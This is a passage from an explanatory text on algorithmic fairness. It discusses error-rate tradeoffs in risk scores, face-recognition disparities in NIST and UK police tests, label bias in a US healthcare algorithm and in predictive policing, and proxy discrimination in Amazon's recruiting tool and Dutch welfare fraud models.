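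One reply is that a defendant's risk score, unlike a coin's bias, has a history. If past policing or poverty raised the measured risk of one group, detaining more of its harmless members adds to a disadvantage they did not choose. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman gives another reply: precision matters for deciding what to believe about a person, while error rates matter for deciding what to do, because that decision has to weigh the harm of being wrong. A large gap in error rates can then be a reason to collect better data, or to replace detention with something less damaging, such as a text-message reminder of the court date.

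These replies support measuring error rates, but they are a weaker argument for forcing the rates to be equal. Equalizing them with an existing score would usually require a court to use a different threshold for each race, so two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their race. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward data to compare rules that detained the same number of people. They estimated that equal false positive rates would have meant about 7% more violent crime by released defendants than a single threshold, and that 14% of the people detained would have been released under the single threshold. A more accurate score could reduce mistakes in both groups without this tradeoff, if the information needed to build one exists.

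### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Software that analyses faces also makes more mistakes about some groups than others, but unequal base rates do not explain this. Judging whether two photographs show the same person does not require a forecast, and good software can do it with near-perfect accuracy. An error gap is therefore a defect that developers may be able to fix.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru drew attention to such gaps in *Gender Shades* (2018), which tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and classified each by skin type. The products had overall error rates between 6% and 12%, but they misclassified darker-skinned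 women far more often than lighter-skinned men.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, a little over a year after the original measurements, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
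| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies had released new versions and cut their errors, while Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the audit, did about as badly as the others had at first. This suggests that public criticism contributed to the improvement, although the companies were not a random sample and Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for Amazon or Kairos. The follow-up reused the same portraits, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other photographs.

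Amazon objected that labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is. That is correct, so both audits provide only limited evidence about police use. Evidence on recognition comes mainly from government laboratories.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. Some tests are one-to-one, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photo. Others are one-to-many, as when police search a database for an unknown face. In both, a false positive means the software matches photos of two different people.

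In December 2019 NIST published tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. In one-to-one tests, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. False negatives varied much less between groups. Many algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training photographs are one cause.

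The size of the problem differed greatly between products. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that one-to-many algorithms from six suppliers had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups, and that more accurate algorithms generally had smaller gaps. The association, which represents the industry, also acknowledges that most algorithms produced relatively more false positives for some groups. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that gaps remained in NIST's latest one-to-one results.

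### Police face search in the United Kingdom

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month against roughly 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it commissioned. Officers submit a still image, such as a frame from a security camera, and the software returns a list of similar faces. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm then in use, an older product from the company Cognitec, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

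The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images balanced by ethnicity and gender. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photo was in the database, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the volunteer's photo was absent, so any match above the threshold was false. The next table gives the share of those searches that produced a false match.

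| Match threshold | Correct match found, everyone | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

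At 0.80, the rate for Black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is unreliable because the white rate is so close to zero that its margin of error is as large as the rate itself, but the rate for Black people is clearly higher. The gap is smaller for Black men, whose rate at this threshold was only 0.4%.

A false match harms the person in the database whose photo comes up, not the person in the submitted image. Since most false matches share the ethnicity and gender of the submitted face, who is harmed depends on whose faces are submitted as well as on the algorithm. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that searches had the same demographic mix as arrests. Black women then made up 9% of the top-ranked false matches, but only about 1% of the arrests in its figures.

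The Home Office did not publish the threshold that police used, but it reported a correct match rate above 99% at the operational setting. That rate rules out a threshold of 0.90 and suggests one of about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities are large. The Home Office summary describes these disparities as arising "in a limited set of circumstances". Real searches may also be less accurate than the test, because images from security cameras are often poorer than the volunteers' photographs and a database of 19 million faces offers far more chances of a false match than one of 180,000.

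Police could have reduced the disparity by accepting fewer leads. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces got a corrective measure overturned after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects. According to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of it only about a week before publication and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

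Newer software did far better. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that later Cognitec versions had already improved in NIST's demographic tests. The Home Office bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it on the same photographs. Within a range of thresholds, the new algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones, so error rates did not differ between groups. Gaps reappeared outside that range. At a very strict threshold, for instance, it found 97.4% of correct matches for Asian people but 92.5% for Black people. The test used good-quality photographs, so it does not show whether the same range would work for blurred images.

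The results of live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, also depend on the threshold setting. ID Tech Wire reported that the laboratory's 2023 test of the system used by London's Metropolitan Police showed a significant racial imbalance at thresholds of 0.58 and below, and that the force used 0.60. Essex Police paused its live system after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

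The Home Office's main safeguard for database searches is human review. A trained operator and then an investigator must check each match and look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test whether this review removes the bias. Police inspectors published their findings on the practice in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), drawing on the Guardian's coverage, reports that they found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match and taken inappropriate action.

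## Biased labels: when the recorded outcome stands in for another

Both sides in the dispute over COMPAS counted a new arrest as reoffending. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, and an arrest is only a stand-in for that. Police never learn of many crimes, and two people who commit the same offence may face different risks of arrest depending on where they live.

Label bias is systematic error in a recorded outcome that stands in for another. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider it present in virtually every real use of risk scores. Systematic errors can raise or lower the scores of a whole group, whereas random errors do less damage because they tend to cancel out over many records.

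Suppose a health insurer wants to find its sickest patients and trains a model to predict their medical spending. In one group, each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year. In another, whose members live further from clinics and see doctors less often, it leads to $1,500. A model that predicts spending perfectly will predict $6,000 for both a first-group patient with three illnesses and a second-group patient with four. If the insurer offers extra help to patients whose predicted spending is at least $6,000, people in the second group have to be sicker to get it.

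More records from the second group would not help, because they would contain the same error. In experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), even weak label bias made models markedly less fair, and label bias did considerably more harm than a shortage of data about the disadvantaged group.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case closely resembles this example. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. The industry estimates that such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

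*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Its inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

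The researchers had the scores, inputs and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They compared Black and white patients with the same score.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. At the median score, average spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so the score was well calibrated for cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile of the score, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

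The two findings are consistent because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and planned operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their study could not separate them.

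### What a different label changed

The study's most quoted result is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill.

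The swaps used each patient's actual number of conditions, which a working model would have to predict, and they always replaced a white patient with a Black patient. The 46.5% is therefore better read as a measure of the disparity's size than as a forecast of what an improved model would achieve.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained three models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. None used race as an input. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk, all drawn from a group held out of the training data. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

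| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, but that group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending.

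Whether cost is a suitable label depends on the purpose of the programme. Predicting cost is reasonable if the aim is to save money, and it was normal in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent medical crises, so illness or avoidable costs would match their purpose more closely. If a hospital only wanted to find expensive patients, cost would no longer be a stand-in, and the question would be whether that aim justified the disparity.

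The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this group had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was an experiment on the company's data, and the researchers hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product.

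### The response from regulators and vendors

The manufacturer was Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database, the company thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many things meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise.

The hospital's records give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score level. Enrolment depended on eligibility rules as well as doctors' decisions, but the process as a whole corrected little of the disparity.

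New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive the day after the study was published. *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that they told the company to prove the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, because state law prohibits insurers from relying on discriminatory algorithms. NIHCM, which funded the study, noted in *Research Insights* that the researchers offered other organisations free help removing bias from their health algorithms. In 2020 the consultancy Milliman applied the study's definition of bias to two of its own models, which use diagnoses to score Medicare patients, and found no sign of it. A vendor's test of its own product is weak evidence, but it shows that other companies can repeat the comparison.

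A federal rule of 2024 prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that changing priorities and a reorganisation had left the government's enforcement plans unclear. A court later struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the others remain in force.

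Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, notes that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### Patrols that follow recorded crime

A policing model can influence its own label, because officers record more crime in the places where it sends them.

PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecast where crime would occur. It borrowed a model that seismologists use for aftershocks, in which each event temporarily raises the expected number of events nearby. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to the analogy: seismographs are everywhere, so they detect an earthquake wherever it happens, but police officers are not, and PredPol's data included incidents that officers had discovered themselves.

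In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's algorithm on existing police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts that these records were concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods, although a national survey indicated that drug use was fairly evenly spread across the city. The algorithm picked out the same neighbourhoods as hotspots. The chapter adds that extra patrols there produce more arrests, which then become new training data. Lum and Isaac did not observe this feedback in the field, because no officers followed the algorithm's forecasts.

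To see how the loop could work, suppose two districts have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in one and 40 in the other. The police divide 100 patrols in the same proportion, and each patrol discovers one incident. The new records are again 60 and 40, which seems to confirm the forecast. If the police instead send all 100 patrols to the first district, the recorded totals become 160 and 40.

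In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign and colleagues (2017) used a mathematical model to prove that police can keep returning to the same areas whatever the true crime rate. Incidents that residents report weaken this loop because they do not depend on where officers are. The loop should therefore be weaker for burglary, which victims often report, than for drug offences, which officers mostly have to find. In the model, residents' reports cannot eliminate the loop, but changing the data that goes into the system can. In the example above, dividing each district's discoveries by its number of patrols would give one discovery per patrol in each district, showing that crime was equal.

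Evidence from actual use is scarcer and less alarming. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. Officers patrolled locations chosen by an algorithm on some days and by human analysts on others, and the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold predictive policing software. The trial does not show whether both methods sent officers to places that the police already watched too closely, since the analysts also relied on police data.

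### How a biased label passes an audit

The measures in the previous two sections can all look satisfactory even when the label is wrong. In the invented example below, a model predicts high medical spending without error, and a hospital enrols everyone it flags. All the high spenders are seriously ill, but some seriously ill patients spend little.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
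| Seriously ill | 100 | 150 |
| High spenders, all enrolled | 90 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 9% | 9% |
| High spenders missed | 0% | 0% |
| Seriously ill patients missed | 10% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 1.0, and the error rates for spending are zero in both groups. An audit based on spending counts a sick patient with low costs as a correct rejection, so the auditor can find the problem only by measuring errors against illness.

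At the real hospital, Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those automatically identified for the programme. That works out at about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, so white patients would have appeared to be at a disadvantage under a four-fifths calculation.

The same problem affects the pymetrics models, which used resemblance to current employees as a stand-in for doing a job well. It also affects error rates for COMPAS if police are more likely to arrest one group for the same conduct.

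Adding input data can make a model trained on biased labels worse at predicting the outcome of interest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to arrest, so if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, this person has probably committed fewer crimes. But a model trained on arrests will use the neighbourhood to raise the person's score, because another arrest is more likely. This makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

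They proved a general condition for this. If a model is linear in a feature, leaving that feature out improves predictions of the true outcome when, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the feature is correlated in opposite directions with the recorded label and the true outcome.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tried this on a synthetic version of the hospital data. They trained two models to predict cost, one using all the available information and the other using only current health. At every programme size they tested, the second model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients, without any change to the label.

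### Checking a label against an independent measure

An auditor can check a label by taking people from different groups who have the same score and comparing them on a measure from another source. Obermeyer and colleagues used laboratory results to check spending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones. The number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after the study adjusted for how much people sped.

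Good independent measures are often expensive to collect, but a small sample may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compares possible labels before anyone builds a full model. Its developers tested it on the hospital case with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and report that it could identify the least biased label.

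Some methods look for suspicious labels without an independent measure, by checking where a model's predictions disagree with the records. They work less well when the model has learned the systematic error in those records. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which tests this approach on images, therefore recommends treating the results as signs of possible bias, not as estimates of its size.

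A common objection is that every available measure is imperfect, so a new label may replace one bias with another. The count of chronic conditions, for example, depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a similar problem with family histories of disease, which are less complete for some racial groups than for others.

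If Black patients see doctors less often, the count of diagnoses probably understates their illness, and the true gap at equal scores would be larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. Laboratory results in the same study, which depend less on a doctor's judgement, showed the same pattern. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either would be alone.

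Crime is harder to measure than a medical condition, because most offences have no equivalent of a blood test. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of later arrests for 25,918 felony cases, but they had to simulate who went on to offend, using a range of assumptions. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. It made predictions worse if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data alone could not show which assumption was right.

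## Protected traits and their proxies

The place of an arrest can indicate a defendant's race in a city where Black and white residents live in different neighborhoods. A model that uses this information can therefore sort people by race, even if its developers left race out of its inputs.

Suppose a lender knows each applicant's ethnicity, first name and number of missed payments. A model that includes ethnicity uses a protected trait directly. A first name is a pure proxy if it helps the model only by revealing ethnicity. In that case, applicants of the same ethnicity default at the same rate whatever their first names. Missed payments may be more common in one ethnic group, but they also predict default among applicants of the same ethnicity, so the lender has a reason to use them apart from what they reveal about ethnicity.

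An analyst can test whether an input is a pure proxy or has predictive value of its own by checking whether it still predicts the outcome among people in the same group. Many inputs are partly both. For example, a postcode may reveal ethnicity and also reflect local unemployment. A biased label will distort the comparison.

Using a protected trait directly is the clearest case of what the law calls disparate treatment or direct discrimination, but an organisation can often justify using an input that correlates with the trait.

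### Why deleting the trait changes little

Suppose a city trains a model to find benefit claims that contain errors. Its records show errors in 10% of claims from group A and 30% of claims from group B, and within each group the rate is the same in the north of the city as in the south. But most of group B lives in the north.

| District | Group A | Group B | Error rate for the whole district |
|---|---|---|---|
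| North | 100 people, 10% errors | 900 people, 30% errors | 28% |
| South | 900 people, 10% errors | 100 people, 30% errors | 12% |

The city investigates anyone whose predicted error rate is above 20%. If the model uses group membership, the city investigates everyone in group B and nobody in group A. If the city removes group membership but keeps the district, the model predicts 28% for everyone in the north and 12% for everyone in the south. The city then investigates everyone in the north, which includes 900 of the 1,000 people in group B and 100 of the 1,000 in group A.

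Deleting the trait has shrunk the gap from 100 percentage points to 80. The district is a pure proxy here, because it adds no information once the group is known. The deletion has also created a new problem for the 100 members of group A in the north, whom the city now investigates because of who their neighbours are.

Real models have more inputs. If three inputs each matched group membership for 90% of people, and their mismatches were independent, going by the majority of the three would identify the group correctly for 97.2%. The city's model could then use group membership almost as accurately as if it had been given it directly.

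### Amazon's recruiting tool

An ordinary CV contains many such clues. Almost everything publicly known about Amazon's abandoned screening tool comes from Dastin's *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

According to people familiar with the project, an Amazon team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models to rate applicants for particular jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models were not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's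 colleges.

Amazon edited its recruiting models to treat terms such as "women's" neutrally, but this did not guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. One source said they favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". The word "women's" comes close to stating the applicant's sex, but the verbs are harder to classify. They are probably pure proxies for sex, since using "executed" on a CV has little to do with writing good software, but nobody has published the data needed to test this.

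Amazon declined to discuss the tool's problems and said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. It did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations. The sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on the rankings alone.

Dastin gives no selection rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. Bias was also not the only reason the project ended. The sources said the results were almost random, with unqualified people recommended for all kinds of jobs. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

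### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a protected trait directly. Its benefits office helps parents pay for childcare, usually in advance, and reclaims the money if they turn out not to qualify. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to find applications likely to be wrong.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) investigated the benefits office's model for scoring childcare benefit applications and published its findings in July 2020 as *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The office had trained the model on correct and incorrect applications, with a few dozen inputs such as the distance between home and childcare. Each application got a score from 0 to 1, and every month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. They could not see which inputs had produced a score.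 A check could delay payment, and the parent usually had to send in evidence.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Being non-Dutch raised the score in combination with other inputs but could not produce a high score alone. The model counted people with Dutch and another nationality as Dutch. But the office also held records of dual nationality, and its staff used them in separate fraud investigations. In 2014, for example, they pulled data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,074 applicants for childcare benefit.

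The office had added the nationality input because of the results of earlier checks. Nationality also has some bearing on eligibility, because foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. In its fining decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the data protection authority rejected this as a justification. The office could have used a more precise input: whether the applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit. An eligible non-Dutch parent would then have looked no riskier than a Dutch one.

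The regulator concluded that the input was discriminatory and fined the finance minister €2.75 million, of which €1 million was for the model. The rest was for keeping records of dual nationality and for using nationality in fraud investigations. The minister accepted the findings. The office had already dropped the input in October 2018, but only because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. In 2017 the tax authority had told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select these parents for extra checks, and it did not correct this until 2019.

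Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further and called the model racial profiling, because it treated foreign nationality as a sign of likely wrongdoing. Amnesty also reported that a missing signature or a late payment could be enough for the authorities to label a parent a fraudster and demand the money back at once. Some families lost their jobs or homes, and some couples divorced. The tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to demand repayment even when the accusation was false.

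Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model probably accounts for only part of that total. If it selected 100 applications a month, it would have selected 7,200 in six years, although the office also said it checked every application that scored above 0.8, which could have meant more. Amnesty does not attribute all the harm to the model either. Harsh recovery rules turned a suspicion or a small mistake into a debt of tens of thousands of euros, regardless of how the office had selected the parent.

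### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Some only had to show documents, while others had investigators in their homes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative news organisation, obtained the model and its code after long negotiations. The city refused to release the training data but disclosed it by accident, without the labels.

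The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 facts about language. The journalists tested these inputs in two ways, treating the top 10% of scores in the training data as high risk.

The auditors first compared the scores of actual groups, such as men and women. They then made two copies of the data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, with all other inputs unchanged, and scored both. In this second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be rated high risk, and people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely as people with good Dutch.

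Changing an input in this way measures how the model uses that input directly. This test would miss the disparity in the two-district model above, because that model doesn't use a person's group. Comparing the actual groups would reveal the 80-point gap. The two tests also gave very different results for parents in Rotterdam. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but changing everyone's record to that of a parent of one child raised the high-risk share to only 1.09 times its normal level. Most of the difference therefore came from other inputs associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

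The journalists also combined traits. When they gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model flagged people more than five times as often as when everyone had the profile of a single Dutch man.

It is less clear whether the language inputs were pure proxies. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selection by language to be indirect discrimination by origin. But Rotterdam's label covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches of the rules, and someone who struggles to read Dutch may make more mistakes on a form. The journalists could not check this because the city withheld information on who had broken the rules. They showed that the model gave certain groups higher scores, but not whether those groups broke the rules more often.

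There is little reason to keep such inputs if the model predicts poorly. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than choosing people at random. Age was its most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample would have included about 880.

Rotterdam's own tests found bias in the model that the city could not remove, and it suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists published their findings. The city had changed the inputs four times by then. It later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it pointed out that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

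### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, a model that would choose which new welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found a real problem. The model used only 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also left out postcodes and tried to avoid other proxies. It trained the model on data from about 3,400 past investigations.

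In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, and had experts check the results. The next table shows figures Lighthouse Reports obtained for this first version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who should not have been flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
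| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model did not use nationality as an input, but it still disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. Dutch applicants did worse on the last measure, because flags on them were more often wrong. As with COMPAS, the city had to decide which measure to equalise. It chose the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of those with a Western one.

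The city then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. Suppose investigators found a problem in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 40 of 100 Western cases. Counting each non-Western case with a problem as 0.83 and each Western one as 1.25 brings both totals to 50. For cases without a problem, the weights are swapped, with 1.25 for non-Western cases and 0.83 for Western ones, which keeps each group's total at 100. In the weighted data, nationality is then unrelated to whether investigators found a problem, so an input that only reveals nationality does not help the model predict the outcome. Amsterdam's weights followed this pattern. The city needed to know people's nationality to calculate them, although the finished model did not use it.

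Reweighting nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened an existing gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The journalists found this; the city had not checked for parenthood.

In 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

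The threshold was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. That would explain the excess flags, but not why the bias changed direction. With so few applications, part of the change may be due to chance. The applicants may also have differed from the people in the old records, as they probably did at pymetrics.

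In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the team wanted another year to improve the model. They pointed out that the city was returning to caseworkers who, by its own figures, were also biased against women and Dutch nationals.

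A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check since 2022 for a different reason, which making the model fairer would not have addressed. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and the council thought it disproportionate to score everyone in order to find them.

### Whether to remove every proxy

Amnesty wants a legal ban on using nationality, ethnicity and their proxies to score people as potential suspects. It argues that such scores count some people's behaviour against everyone who shares their background. A ban would also be easier for an outsider to enforce than an audit, because a list of inputs is easier to check than a model's effects. And when a model barely outperforms random selection, as in Rotterdam, the government loses little by removing an input.

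The main objection to removing proxies is that almost every useful input is correlated with some protected trait. Suppose that, in each of two equally large groups, 10% of borrowers with no missed payments default, compared with 40% of those who have missed some. In group A, 20% of borrowers have missed payments, compared with 50% in group B. A lender that removes this input as a proxy, and has no other, can only give everyone the overall default rate of 20.5%. If it refuses anyone above 20%, it will turn down every borrower, including the 80% of group A and 50% of group B who have never missed a payment. Credit models that ignore group membership can also misjudge the risk of a whole group.

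Removing proxies may not prevent bias either. Amsterdam left out the obvious ones, and its model was still biased. The city discovered this only because it could break down the results by nationality. France's social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its fraud model for bias, so it could not know whether the model was biased.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an organisation can keep a protected trait out of its model and still use it in an audit. The risk is that data collected for one purpose will be used for another. The Dutch benefits office kept records of dual nationality that it didn't need, covering 1.4 million people in 2018, and its investigators searched them.

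Dutch opinion has since moved towards using less profiling. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times (2026) reported. In an interview for Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts said it is almost impossible to rule out discrimination in advance, because one can only really establish it after it has happened. She would rather address its deeper causes than adjust the model afterwards.

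### EU rules on sensitive data for bias testing

European data protection law prohibits organisations from processing special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Nationality, sex and age are not special categories. Amsterdam could therefore test for bias by nationality more easily than by ethnicity, even though ethnicity was closer to the city's concern.

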